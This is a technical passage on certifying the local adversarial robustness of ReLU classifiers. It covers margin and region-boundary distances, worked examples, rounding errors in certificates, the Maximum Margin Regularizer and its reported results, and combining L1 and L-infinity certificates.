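When a hidden unit's gradient is zero, for instance because all the units that feed it are off, its pre-activation is constant throughout the region. If the constant is not zero, the distance is infinite and the unit does not affect the minimum. If the constant is zero, as for one unit in the network of Stargalla and colleagues, the ratio is 0/0, and code should explicitly skip the unit to keep an undefined value out of the minimum. This kind of unit is an exception to the statement by Lee and colleagues that the distance is always zero at an input with more than one possible activation pattern. The statement is correct when the input lies on a genuine hyperplane.

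A zero margin gradient makes d_D infinite, but this does not imply perfect robustness. At (−1, −1), both units of the example are off, so f₂ is 0 and its gradient vanishes. Small steps leave the margin at 3, and a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow. The L2 radius is 2.67 because the line 4x₁ + x₂ = 6 lies at that distance in another region. The local certificate at this input is d_B = 1.41.

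### Three inputs

The table gives both distances and the true radius at three inputs. The true radius is the smallest distance from the input to any of the three pieces of the tie line, excluding their extensions.

| Input | Norm | d_B | d_D | True radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.3, 0.5) | L2 | 0.3 | 0.073 | 0.073 |
| | L-infinity | 0.3 | 0.060 | 0.060 |
| | L1 | 0.3 | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | L2 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 0.849 |
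| | L-infinity | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| | L1 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.875 |
| (1.2, 2.2) | L2 | 0.2 | 0.243 | 0.283 |
| | L-infinity | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| | L1 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.4 |

At (1.3, 0.5) the pre-activations are 1.8 and 0.3, so both units are on. The score f₂ is 1.8 + 0.9 = 2.7, which leaves class 1 a margin of 0.3. The margin gradient is −(4, 1). Dividing 0.3 by the gradient's dual norm gives a radius of 0.073 for L2 (dual norm 4.12), 0.060 for L-infinity (dual norm 5) and 0.075 for L1 (dual norm 4). The second unit changes state at x₁ = 1, which is 0.3 away in every norm because that unit's gradient is (1, 0). The first unit's line is further away, so d_B = 0.3. Since d_D is well below d_B in each norm, the theorem applies and all three radii are exact.

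At (0.5, 0.5) the second unit is off, f₂ is 1 and the margin is 2. The gradient of f₂ is (1, 1), so d_D is 2/1.414 = 1.414 in L2, 2/2 = 1 in L-infinity and 2/1 = 2 in L1. But the line x₁ = 1 is only 0.5 away, and beyond it the second unit is on and f₂ rises much faster. The nearest ties are on the line 4x₁ + x₂ = 6. The left side is 2.5 at the input and has to rise by 3.5, so the exact radii are 3.5/4.12 = 0.849 in L2, 3.5/5 = 0.7 in L-infinity and 3.5/4 = 0.875 in L1. They are attained at (1.32, 0.71), (1.2, 1.2) and (1.375, 0.5), all in the region where both units are on. In L1 the formula overstates the radius by a factor of almost 2.3.

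The third input, (1.2, 2.2), belongs to class 2, with f₂ = 3.4 + 0.6 = 4 and a margin of 1. Both units are on, so the gradient is again (4, 1), and d_D is 0.243 in L2, 0.2 in L∞ and 0.25 in L1. The second unit's boundary, x₁ = 1, is 0.2 away. This time f₂ has to fall to reach the tie, and it falls more slowly once x₁ drops below 1. The L2 formula leads to (0.965, 2.141), where f₂ is 3.11 and the network still predicts class 2. The nearest tie in L2 is the corner (1, 2), at a distance of 0.283. In L1, reaching the tie at x₁ + x₂ = 3 takes a total change of 0.4.

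In L-infinity, the nearest point of the decision hyperplane is the corner, 0.2 away. Here d_D equals d_B, so by the theorem the formula gives the exact radius. The formula can therefore be exact for an input in one norm but not for the same input in another.

### What d_D is worth when d_B is smaller

The second case of the theorem is by far the more common one in ordinarily trained networks, but d_D can still bound the radius. If the nearest point of the decision hyperplane lies in Q(x), the affine formula is correct there, so the tie is real and d_D is an upper bound on the radius. At (0.7, 1.8), for example, the margin is 0.5 and the L2 distances are d_B = 0.3 and d_D = 0.354. The nearest point of the decision hyperplane is (0.95, 2.05), which is still to the left of x₁ = 1, so the radius must lie between 0.3 and 0.354. It is 0.340, and the nearest tie is just across the boundary, at about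 (1.03, 1.88).

If the nearest point lies outside the region, d_D is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance. In L2, it was too large at (0.5, 0.5) and too small at (1.2, 2.2), and you can't tell from its value alone which error has occurred. Croce and Hein therefore call it just an approximation of the distance in this case.

In L1 and L-infinity, the hyperplane may have more than one nearest point, and the upper bound holds if at least one of them is in the region. From (0.5, 0.5), any split of an increase of 2 between the two coordinates is a shortest L1 step to the hyperplane x₁ + x₂ = 3. One such step ends at (0.5, 2.5), which is in the region, so 2.0 is a valid but loose upper bound on the L1 radius.

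Running the network at the nearest point can show that d_D is an upper bound on the robustness radius, even when that point is outside the region. From (0.5, 0.5), the L2 formula gives (1.5, 1.5) as the nearest point, where f₂ is 4.5. The class has changed, so d_D = 1.414 is an upper bound. At (0.965, 2.141) the class does not change, so the same check gives no bound.

Information from the current region cannot improve the lower bound d_B, even though the bound is loose in this example. If we replace the coefficient 3 in f₂ with a larger k, the scores and gradients at (0.5, 0.5) and both region boundaries stay the same, because the second unit is off there. d_B and d_D are therefore unchanged. But the L1 radius becomes 0.5 + 1.5/(k + 1), which falls from 0.875 at k = 3 to 0.51 at k = 149. Any L1 guarantee above 0.5 would be false for a large enough k, so proving a larger radius requires information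 from the other side of the boundary.

### The algorithm and its cost

For a general network the calculation takes five steps:

1. Run the network on x. Record the logits, the predicted class c and the pre-activation t_i of every hidden unit.
2. For each competing class s, back-propagate f_c − f_s to the input to obtain w_s, and divide the margin by ‖w_s‖_q. The smallest ratio is d_D.
3. For each hidden unit, compute the gradient v_i of its pre-activation and divide |t_i| by ‖v_i‖_q, skipping units whose gradient is zero. The smallest ratio is d_B. With max pooling, include the comparisons within each pool.
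4. If d_D ≤ d_B, return d_D as the robustness radius. Otherwise return d_B as a lower bound.
5. In the second case, run the network at the nearest point of the decision hyperplane. If class c is no longer strictly ahead there, return d_D as an upper bound.

The constants a_i never appear, because the forward pass has already produced the numerators. We need these constants only to write down the hyperplanes. *Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* (2020) obtains the gradients by back-propagation with the on/off states held fixed, and the constants by a forward pass on an all-zero input with the same fixed states. Both depend only on the activation pattern, so one can describe a region without having an input inside it.

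Step 2 takes little computation. With ten classes, it requires nine gradients, or ten if one computes the gradient of each logit and subtracts. Step 3 requires a gradient norm for every hidden unit, and a modest network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units has 3,072 hidden units. The gradient of a first-layer unit is its row of weights, so one can compute the first-layer norms once and reuse them for every input. In a network with one hidden layer, d_B therefore takes almost no computation beyond the forward pass. In deeper layers, the gradients change with the activation pattern, so each input needs a new calculation.

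Singla and Feizi multiply out the matrix product for V one layer at a time, starting from the first weight matrix. Each intermediate product holds the gradients of all units in one layer, so a single pass gives every hyperplane of the region and the gradients of the logits. This is faster than the obvious method of calling automatic differentiation once per unit.

Singla and Feizi report 0.0037 seconds per input for three hidden layers of 1,024 units on MNIST and 0.0387 seconds for seven such layers on CIFAR-10. Three established methods for computing lower bounds took between 0.7 and 1.3 seconds on the first network and between 12 and 21 on the second. Singla and Feizi copied the times for these three methods from the original papers, so differences in hardware and code account for some unknown part of the gap. The faster method also gives a weaker result, as Croce and colleagues found when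 they compared their own local bounds with those from established methods.

Lee and colleagues compute the same gradients without writing out any matrices. They freeze every unit in its current state, which makes the network affine, and feed in the zero vector and each of the d unit vectors. Subtracting the response to the zero vector from that to a unit vector gives the derivative of every hidden unit with respect to the corresponding coordinate. For an MNIST image this takes 785 forward passes, all in parallel. When they used the distances in training, a step took 0.31 seconds with one back-propagation per unit and 0.027 seconds with this method, compared with 0.0013 seconds for an ordinary step that computes no distances.

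Both methods do roughly the arithmetic of d forward passes, so the amount of computation grows with the number of pixels. For colour images of 299 × 299 pixels, d is about 270,000. Lee and colleagues judged the distances impractical to compute at that size without a cluster of GPUs and estimated the stability of the gradients by sampling instead.

For L2 they use the ratio. For L1 they search for the largest ball whose corners all lie in the region, which is enough because the region is convex. An L1 ball has 2d corners, or 1,568 for MNIST. They call the same search intractable for L-infinity, whose ball has 2^d corners. Hölder's inequality makes the search unnecessary because, for each hyperplane, the dual norm already accounts for the worst corner. In a footnote they credit Croce and colleagues with the general formula.

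### What rounding does to the guarantee

The theorem assumes exact real arithmetic, so rounding can affect the result, as it does for the third input of the example. Both L-infinity distances are exactly 0.2, but in 64-bit floating-point arithmetic 1.2 − 1 evaluates to 0.19999999999999996. Code that follows the steps above therefore finds d_D slightly larger than d_B and reports only a lower bound, even though the theorem gives the exact radius.

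The opposite mistake is worse. If d_D is slightly larger than d_B but rounding makes it appear no larger, the reported number is still almost a valid lower bound. However, the label "exact" can be badly wrong, because the true margin may start to rise just before it reaches zero, leaving the nearest real tie far away. Running the network just beyond the supposed tie reveals the error.

Murray (2026) points out in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that rounding affects both the calculation of the certificate and the execution of the network. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) attacked the certificate calculation for the formula used here, the L2 distance |⟨w, x⟩ + b|/‖w‖₂ from x to a linear classifier's decision hyperplane. They moved from x towards the hyperplane by the computed radius, sampled floating-point perturbations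 near that point, and kept those no longer than the radius. If one of these changed the class, the certificate was false.

The attack should never succeed against a sound certificate. On random linear classifiers with up to 100 inputs, it succeeded in about half the cases when ordinary software also computed the length of the perturbation. It succeeded in about 5% when a guaranteed upper bound on the true length was used instead, so that only errors in the radius and the classifier counted. On linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits, the highest success rates under these two methods were 23.24% and 0.16%.

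These perturbations typically exceed the true radius by far too little to matter in practice; for one MNIST image the error was in the 13th decimal place. Jin and colleagues show that subtracting a fixed constant from every radius is not a safe correction, whatever the constant, because the error depends on the number of operations and the size of the values. With inputs and a bias in the billions and weights of a few billionths, they produced radius errors of around 1,000.

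Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with an interval and, at each operation, rounds the lower end down and the upper end up. The certificate is the lower end of the final interval. With this change, their attack on the random classifiers never succeeded.

For a ReLU network, one would compute intervals for both d_D and d_B this way. The exact case then requires the upper end of the interval for d_D to be no larger than the lower end of the interval for d_B, and the radius lies within the interval for d_D. If the interval for some pre-activation contains zero, that unit's state is uncertain, and the certificate is zero unless one treats the unit separately.

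Using interval arithmetic in the certificate does not fix the second problem. Murray examined a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions, without rounding, but the networks it certifies still run in 32-bit arithmetic. On three image classifiers, he found certified inputs with a nearby input that the network classified differently, at L2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the radii normally certified for these models, 0.141 to 0.3, a search over ordinary 8-bit images found no false certificates.

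That reassuring result depends on the weights. Murray added a bias of one million to every unit in the last hidden layer of the MNIST model and cancelled its effect in the output layer. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but the large intermediate values made the rounding errors about a million times larger. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and the search refuted 24 of those certificates. On a similarly altered CIFAR-10 model, it refuted 370, or 7.9%. The local formula would be no safer against this change, because the added bias moves the last layer's region boundaries far from every input, so in real arithmetic d_B could only grow.

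Murray bounds how far the rounded scores can differ from the exact ones anywhere in the ball, and requires that much extra margin. The same correction applies to the local formula. If rounding changes the margin against class s by at most e_s throughout the ball, m_s(x) − e_s replaces m_s(x) in the numerator. At (1.3, 0.5), a margin error of 10⁻⁶ would lower the L2 radius by about 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

An exact radius always needs this correction, because the margin at that distance is zero and any error can change the prediction. A certificate that stops at d_B usually doesn't need it, because the margin there is usually well above zero. At (0.5, 0.5) the L2 certificate is 0.5, and the margin anywhere within that distance is at least 2 − 0.5 × 1.414 = 1.29, so an error of one millionth in the margin does not change the certificate.

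## Networks trained for large affine regions: how often the radius is exact

The margin formula gives the exact radius only if no ReLU changes state closer to the input than the nearest tie between classes. A network with a thousand hidden units has a thousand hyperplanes where a ReLU can change state, and after ordinary training at least one is almost always closer than the tie. In 2019, Croce and colleagues added a training penalty that pushes these hyperplanes away from the training images, then counted the test images whose L2 radius they could compute exactly. The share rose from about 1% to nearly all images on traffic signs, but stayed below 1% on handwritten digits. Although the networks were small, these counts are still the main evidence on how often the formula is exact.

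### The Maximum Margin Regularizer

For a training image x with true label y, the penalty, called the Maximum Margin Regularizer (MMR), is

MMR(x) = max(0, 1 − d_B(x)/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d̄_D(x)/γ_D).

Each term is a hinge that decreases linearly with distance and stays at zero beyond a threshold, γ_B for region boundaries and γ_D for decision hyperplanes. An image already far enough from every hyperplane therefore doesn't affect the weights through the penalty.

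The bar marks a signed version of d_D that uses the true label instead of the predicted class:

d̄_D(x) = min over s ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_s(x)) / ‖∇f_y(x) − ∇f_s(x)‖_q.

The signed distance to the decision hyperplane is positive if the network classifies x correctly and negative if it doesn't. Without the sign, training would push misclassified images deeper into the wrong class, because that also increases their distance to the hyperplane.

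For example, the two-unit network of the previous section predicts class 1 at (1.3, 0.5), where the L2 distances are d_B = 0.3 and d_D = 0.073. If both thresholds are 1 and class 1 is the correct label, the penalty is 0.7 + 0.927 = 1.627. If class 2 is correct, d̄_D is −0.073 and the penalty is 0.7 + 1.073 = 1.773. Training then lowers the second term by moving the decision hyperplane towards the point and eventually past it.

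Rescaling a hidden unit's weights and bias doesn't reduce the region term, for the same reason that rescaling the logits leaves d_D unchanged, so training has to shift or turn the unit's hyperplane. One easy way is to give the unit such a large bias that it is on, or off, for every training image. The unit is then affine on all the training data, which makes the network less flexible, so the penalty probably lowers accuracy somewhat.

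If only the nearest hyperplane moved at each step, the next nearest would soon take its place. Croce and colleagues therefore average each term over several hyperplanes:

(1/k_B) Σ max(0, 1 − d_Bⁱ(x)/γ_B) + (1/k_D) Σ max(0, 1 − d̄_Dⁱ(x)/γ_D),

where d_Bⁱ is the distance to the i-th nearest region-boundary hyperplane, d̄_Dⁱ is the signed equivalent for decision hyperplanes, and the sums run over the k_B and k_D nearest. During training, k_B falls from 10% of the hidden units to 2%, or from about 102 hyperplanes to 20 in a network with 1,024 units. They set k_D to the number of classes, which covers every competitor. The full training loss is the cross-entropy plus λ times this average, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

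Choosing γ_B larger than γ_D puts more weight on keeping region boundaries distant, which makes the radius exact more often. However, the best settings found in the paper's search had equal thresholds, usually 1.5 to 2 times the perturbation size at which robustness was measured. The reported shares of exact cases are therefore probably not the highest the method can reach.

### The exact-case shares

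The exact counts cover MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes) and German Traffic Signs (colour photographs of road signs). Croce and colleagues trained three kinds of network on each dataset. The first has one hidden layer of 1,024 units. The second has the same number of units spread over ten layers of 86 to 124 units each. The third is a small convolutional network with 16 filters in its first layer, 32 in its second, and a final hidden layer of 100 units. It has several thousand ReLUs even on a 28 × 28 image, because each filter produces one unit at every position where it is applied.

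| Dataset | Network | Exact, plain training | Test error, plain | Exact, with MMR | Test error, with MMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | One layer | 1.12% | 12.27% | 99.97% | 11.15% |
| | Ten layers | 0.14% | 11.28% | 94.86% | 12.82% |
| | Convolutional | 0.00% | 6.73% | 0.00% | 7.40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | One layer | 0.37% | 9.61% | 11.22% | 10.22% |
| | Ten layers | 0.04% | 10.53% | 9.90% | 11.73% |
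| | Convolutional | 0.00% | 8.86% | 0.09% | 10.30% |
| MNIST | One layer | 0.02% | 1.59% | 0.20% | 1.51% |
| | Ten layers | 0.02% | 1.81% | 0.06% | 1.87% |
| | Convolutional | 0.00% | 0.97% | 0.00% | 1.17% |

With plain training, the radius is rarely exact. On MNIST, it is exact for 0.02% of images, or two out of 10,000. The regularizer increases this share tenfold for the one-layer MNIST network, but only to 20 images.

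The figure of 99.97% for traffic signs is probably a misprint. Elsewhere in the paper, Croce and colleagues report 12,596 of 12,630 test images, or 99.73%, for what appears to be the same network. The difference of 30 images doesn't affect the conclusion. Both figures must include misclassified images, since the network gets 11.15% of the test set wrong.

In the fully connected networks, the regularizer changed the test error by between −1.1 and +1.5 percentage points, so accuracy fell by little, if at all, compared with plain training of the same network. The comparison is less favourable if the architecture can also change. On traffic signs, the network with almost all radii exact makes about two-thirds more mistakes than the plain convolutional network, which has an error of 6.73%.

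The shares for the convolutional networks are at or near zero on all three datasets. One reason is that d_B is a minimum over all hidden units, and these networks have more of them. Another is probably that a filter uses the same weights at every position. Training can't move one unit's hyperplane without moving those of all the units that share its filter, and a shift that helps at one position may hurt at another.

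For nearly every traffic sign, the regularized one-layer network behaves like a linear classifier between the image and the nearest point where two classes tie. The network need not be linear overall, because different images can have different margin gradients. A comparison with an ordinary linear classifier trained on the same images would help show how much the ReLUs still contribute, but the paper's tables don't include one.

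### Comparison with Wong and Kolter's bounds

Croce and colleagues compared their average single-region bounds with those from a 2018 method by Wong and Kolter, which can continue past the first ReLU to change state. The method fixes a ball of perturbations and works out the range of each pre-activation over that ball. A ReLU whose range includes both signs could be on or off. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains for this type of relaxation, the method replaces such a ReLU with its convex hull, the smallest convex set containing its graph over the range. The relaxed network can produce every output that the real one can, and usually some others, so if all its margins stay positive, those of the real network do too.

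The next table gives average L2 values for the regularized networks and for a second set, which Croce and colleagues trained with a penalty on d_D alone. The upper bounds come from the exact radius where it is known, and otherwise from an attack.

| Network | Single-region bound, full MMR | Wong–Kolter bound, full MMR | Upper bound, full MMR | Wong–Kolter bound, d_D only | Upper bound, d_D only |
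|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs, one layer | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
| Traffic signs, ten layers | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.12 | 0.48 |
| Fashion-MNIST, one layer | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.30 |
| Fashion-MNIST, ten layers | 0.56 | 0.68 | 1.18 | 0.13 | 1.15 |
| MNIST, one layer | 0.22 | 0.69 | 1.69 | 0.35 | 1.69 |
| MNIST, ten layers | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.48 | 0.20 | 1.62 |

The table helps explain why the exact shares vary so much. On MNIST, the one-layer network has an average single-region bound of 0.22, but its average radius is at least 0.69 and may be as large as 1.69. The nearest tie on a typical image is therefore at least three times as far away as the nearest region boundary. On traffic signs, all three averages are 0.69 because the decision hyperplane is usually closer than the nearest region boundary. The region boundaries are further away than on MNIST, and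 the ties may also be closer.

Wong and Kolter's bound is at least as large as the single-region bound in every row, because most ReLUs have only a small effect on the class scores when they change state, and the relaxation takes that into account. The ratio between the two bounds is smaller in the ten-layer MNIST network than in the one-layer network, probably because errors in the relaxation accumulate from layer to layer and make Wong and Kolter's bound looser.

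Croce and colleagues therefore used Wong and Kolter's method rather than their own bound for their main L2 robustness results. The single-region method adds the exact radius when the theorem applies. For the images where it does, the exact radius was on average 14.11% larger than Wong and Kolter's bound for the one-layer MNIST network, 6.53% larger for the one-layer Fashion-MNIST network and 0.59% larger for the one-layer traffic-sign network.

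These gaps are unexpected with only one hidden layer. If no ReLU changes state before the tie, the relaxation is exact, and both methods should give the same radius. The image box may explain the gaps, because Croce and colleagues include it in their distances, which makes their radii larger if the other bounds leave it out. Alternatively, they may have settled some of the "exact" images by also searching a few neighbouring regions. They do not say whether the shares include such images, so the share that a single region settles could be lower than the one in the first table.

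### Penalising the decision distance alone

The penalty on d_D resembles an earlier large-margin loss for general neural networks, while the penalty on d_B comes from the theorem. To test whether the d_B penalty is necessary, Croce and colleagues trained the networks in the last two columns of the table with only the d_D penalty.

Removing the region term lowered the provable bound in all six comparisons. With one hidden layer, the full regularizer gave bounds 1.4 to 2 times as large as those without the region term. With ten layers, the bounds were 2.4 times as large on MNIST and more than 5 times as large on the other two datasets. Distant region boundaries thus also help Wong and Kolter's method, because it then has to relax fewer ReLUs.

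A larger provable lower bound does not by itself mean that the network is more robust. The upper bounds show no consistent pattern. On the one-layer Fashion-MNIST network, the average upper bound is 0.85 with the full regularizer and 1.30 with d_D alone. The true average radius of the second network could be between 0.31 and 1.30, so it may well be more robust than the first. The bounds establish which network is more robust only on traffic signs, where the lower bounds with the full regularizer, 0.69 and 0.64, exceed the upper bounds with d_D alone, 0.63 and 0.48.

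Croce and colleagues aimed to compare networks with similar test errors, but the networks trained with d_D alone had lower error in five of the six cases, for example 0.93% instead of 1.51% for the one-layer MNIST network. Some of the gain in provable robustness may therefore come from giving up accuracy. They don't report the share of exact cases for the d_D-only networks, so the ablation doesn't directly measure how much the region term increases it.

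### Using exact radii to check an attack

The gap between an attack's upper bound and the true radius usually can't be measured. But for the regularized one-layer traffic-sign network, the exact L2 radius is known for 12,596 test images. Croce and colleagues used these images to check the Carlini-Wagner attack, which researchers then considered one of the best for L2.

The attack minimises a weighted sum of the squared length of the perturbation and a term that stays positive until the class changes. It finds the weight by binary search. Croce and colleagues allowed 20 rounds of this search and 10,000 optimisation steps, as in the original paper.

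On most images the attack came close to the true radius. But on 2,330 images (18.5%) its perturbation was at least 10% too long, and on 1,145 (9.1%) it was at least 20% too long. In the worst case it was 235% too long. An estimate based on this attack alone can therefore greatly overstate the robustness for a particular image, even if the average looks reasonable.

These cases should have been easy for the attack, since a single projection onto the nearest decision hyperplane solves them, apart from the adjustment for the image box. The errors must come from the optimisation, perhaps from the choice of weight or from stopping before the minimum. They could be larger on ordinary networks, where the path to the nearest tie crosses many affine regions, but the exact radii needed to check this are rarely available for those networks.

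The attack took 16,327 seconds, or roughly 1.3 seconds per image, while the lower bounds and exact radii together took 1,701 seconds, or roughly 0.13 seconds per image. The test covers one network and one attack, with one group of settings, so it can't show how often other attacks overestimate the radius. Researchers can test other attacks the same way, by training a network with large regions, computing the exact radii, and seeing how close the attack comes.

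### Stable ReLUs and mixed-integer verification

The regularizer also helps solvers that don't use the single-region formula. One common approach turns the question of whether a perturbation of size ε can change the class into a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. Suppose that the pre-activation t of a ReLU ranges from l to u over the permitted perturbations, with l negative and u positive. The solver describes the output h using a binary variable z and four inequalities:

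h ≥ 0, h ≥ t, h ≤ uz, h ≤ t − l(1 − z).

With z = 1 these constraints force h = t, so the unit is on, and with z = 0 they force h = 0, so it is off. In the worst case, the solver has to consider all 2ⁿ combinations of the binary variables for n such ReLUs. If l and u have the same sign, the ReLU is stable, meaning h is always t or always 0, and it needs no binary variable.

Moving a region boundary out of the ball of radius ε makes the corresponding ReLU stable, at least where that region's affine formula applies. Stabilizing only some of the ReLUs still makes the solver's task easier, because each additional stable ReLU can halve the number of combinations. This is why the regularizer can help on convolutional networks even though almost none of their radii are exact.

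Croce and colleagues measured the regularizer's effect on solver time for convolutional MNIST networks, using L-infinity perturbations of size 0.1 and a limit of two minutes for each of 1,000 images. With plain training, the solver needed almost 2,000 minutes, the maximum possible under that limit, so it must have run out of time on nearly every image. With the regularizer, it took between 35 and 79 minutes, depending on λ, and settled at least 99.3% of the images. The true speed-up may be larger, because the limit cut off the slow runs. Increasing λ helped up to 2, but the solver was slower again at 3, which Croce and colleagues attribute to the network becoming less robust.

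A network trained on attacked images, a method called adversarial training, can resist attacks and still be hard to verify. For the adversarially trained convolutional MNIST network, the attacks and the solver together found errors on only 3.0% of the images at the same perturbation size, but the verification methods could not rule out errors on any of the others. When Croce and colleagues combined adversarial training with their regularizer, the lower and upper bounds on the error under attack were both 3.6%.

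On CIFAR-10, which is harder, the combination gave an error between 47.9% and 54.2% under L-infinity perturbations of size 2/255. The error on unmodified images was 35.38%, compared with 24.63% after plain training. Accuracy fell much more here than in the exact-case experiments, which did not include CIFAR-10.

In a different setting, *An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (2025) compares solver times with the number of affine regions and the share of neurons whose activation is fixed. Here too, regularizing the weights shortened the solver's running time, as did tightening the ranges of the pre-activations. Training with dropout, which randomly disables units, made the results worse.

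### Later uses of the regularizer

No one seems to have published an independent replication of the exact-case percentages. Other researchers have reused the trained networks or the regularizer, with mixed results.

For *Training Provably Robust Models by Polyhedral Envelope Regularization* (2019), Liu, Salzmann and Süsstrunk downloaded the published networks and tested them with several verification methods. They left the single-region bound out of their results because they found it trivial in practice, even for robust networks. This doesn't contradict the traffic-sign result, since they tested only MNIST and CIFAR-10. For L-infinity, the error rates they obtained with a mixed-integer solver match the published upper bounds to within 0.1 percentage points. This supports the original robustness measurements, but not the reported shares of exact radii, which are for L2.

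Liu and colleagues also kept the hinge, but they replaced the distance inside it with the distance to decision hyperplanes that remain valid across many regions, so their regularizer doesn't need to push every region boundary away. On the one-layer MNIST network, its best version had a verified error of 7.69% for L-infinity perturbations of size 0.1, compared with 14.10% for MMR combined with adversarial training. Enlarging the affine regions makes exact radii possible, but this result shows that it is not the most effective way to obtain good guarantees on MNIST.

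*Fast Geometric Projections for Local Robustness Certification* describes a separate use of MMR, on deeper Fashion-MNIST networks. With 20 hidden layers of 100 units, a method that searches region by region reached a decision on 93 of 100 images at L2 size 0.25, and it didn't run out of time on any of the other seven. On an adversarially trained MNIST network with nine layers of 20 units, it ran out of time on 37 of 100. The datasets differ, so the comparison doesn't isolate the regularizer's effect, but it fits the paper's explanation that adversarial training moves ties between classes away from the data without necessarily moving the region boundaries. The deeper network had poor accuracy. It was provably stable on 86 images, but only 61 of those stable predictions were correct.

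Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues (2021), in *DISCO Verification*, reimplemented the region term for small networks that multiply a few numbers. The task has no classes, so they dropped the decision term. In some cases the number of regions fell by a factor of ten or a hundred, but accuracy also fell, and they found it difficult to get comparable performance with fewer regions.

Despite that reduction, their method, which lists every region and then checks each one, was faster on the regularized network in only two of the eight pairs for which they report both times. In one of those two, with seven inputs and their smallest architecture, the total time was 16.7 seconds with the regularizer and 244 seconds without it. They selected the most accurate network of each type, so the networks in a pair can also differ in other training settings. The penalty acts only around the training points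 and does not limit the number of regions elsewhere.

*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (2024) also trains networks for easier verification, but with a different objective. It reports experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, and describes its largest networks as very close to the limits of the verification tools. *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization* (2026) instead aims for finer regions around the data, and proposes a penalty that encourages small pre-activations early in training. Such a penalty would tend to reduce d_B and make the exact case rarer.

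## One certificate for every norm from L1 and L-infinity distances

A robustness certificate covers one norm. Training a network to resist small L-infinity changes may leave it with no useful guarantee in L1, and vice versa. Croce and Hein show that certificates in L1 and L-infinity are enough to cover every Lp norm with 1 < p < ∞, including L2. The Lp norm of a change is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its absolute entries. The result requires the classifier to be affine around the input, so for a ReLU network it depends on the distance to the boundary of the affine region as well as the distance to a tie between classes.

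### Why a linear classifier is safe in the gap between two balls

Suppose a linear classifier keeps its prediction for all perturbations of L1 size below ε₁ and all perturbations of L-infinity size below ε∞. The L1 ball is a diamond whose tips lie on the coordinate axes, and the L-infinity ball is a cube whose corners lie on the diagonals. If ε₁ is between ε∞ and d·ε∞, neither ball contains the other.

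If a decision hyperplane cuts neither ball, both balls lie in the same half-space as x. That half-space is convex, so it also contains the convex hull of the two balls, including points that belong to neither ball. With several classes, the same argument applies to each decision hyperplane.

The argument fails when the decision boundary bends, because a corner of another class can then reach into the gap between the balls. In the two-unit network from earlier, for example, the input (1.3, 2.2) has true radii of 0.5 in L1 and 0.28 in L-infinity. If the classifier were affine, these radii would guarantee an L2 radius of 0.393, but the network's tie line has a corner at (1, 2), only 0.361 away in L2.

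### The largest ball inside the hull

The dual norms give the size of the guarantee. Measure perturbations from x and write a decision hyperplane as ⟨v, δ⟩ = 1, so that its Lp distance is 1/‖v‖_q. The hyperplane misses the interiors of both balls exactly when

‖v‖_∞ ≤ 1/ε₁ and ‖v‖₁ ≤ 1/ε∞.

The nearest hyperplane that satisfies both conditions is the one with the largest ‖v‖_q. For a fixed total ‖v‖₁, this norm grows as the weight concentrates on fewer coordinates, but no coordinate may exceed 1/ε₁. The best choice therefore fills k coordinates to that limit, where k is ε₁/ε∞ rounded down, and puts the remainder, α/ε₁ with α = ε₁/ε∞ − k, on one more. The largest Lp ball inside the hull has radius

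R_hull = ε₁ / (k + α^q)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

Croce and Hein obtain the same vector v by examining the faces of the hull. The L2 radius is √(ε₁ε∞) when ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number, and slightly larger otherwise.

For an arbitrary classifier, only the union of the two balls is safe. The largest Lp ball inside the union has radius

R_union = (ε∞^p + (ε₁ − ε∞)^p / (d − 1)^(p−1))^(1/p).

The standard inequalities between norms give a still weaker bound, the larger of ε∞ and ε₁ d^((1−p)/p), because they use only one of the two certificates at a time. For 784 inputs, an L1 radius of 1 and an L-infinity radius of 0.1, the L2 guarantees are:

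| Basis | Calculation | L2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| Norm inequalities | max(0.1, 1/28) | 0.1 |
| Union of the balls | √(0.1² + 0.9²/783) | 0.105 |
| Convex hull | 1/√10 | 0.316 |

The union guarantee stops at a perturbation that changes one pixel by 0.1 and each of the other 783 by about 0.00115. An affine classifier can't have its first tie there, because any hyperplane through that point passes through the interior of one of the balls. Its nearest possible tie is at a perturbation that changes ten pixels by 0.1 each.

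The hull formula does not contain the dimension d, whereas the union radius shrinks towards ε∞ as d grows. In L2, the ratio of the hull radius to the union radius is greatest when ε₁/ε∞ is about √d. Croce and Hein put this maximum at about 3.8 for 784 inputs and 5.3 for 3,072, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. In the example, ε₁/ε∞ is 10 instead of the optimal 28, and the hull radius is about 3 times the union radius.

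### The theorem for ReLU networks

For a ReLU network, let ρ₁ and ρ∞ be the local certificates in L1 and L-infinity, each the smaller of d_B and d_D in its norm. Croce and Hein's theorem states that

r_p(x) ≥ ρ₁ / (k + α^q)^(1/q) for every p between 1 and ∞,

where k and α are now the whole and fractional parts of ρ₁/ρ∞.

No region-boundary or decision hyperplane cuts the interior of either ball, by the definition of ρ₁ and ρ∞. The hull argument applies to each hyperplane separately, so each is at least R_hull away in Lp, and d_B and d_D in that norm are therefore both at least R_hull. The single-norm theorem then gives a bound on the robustness radius.

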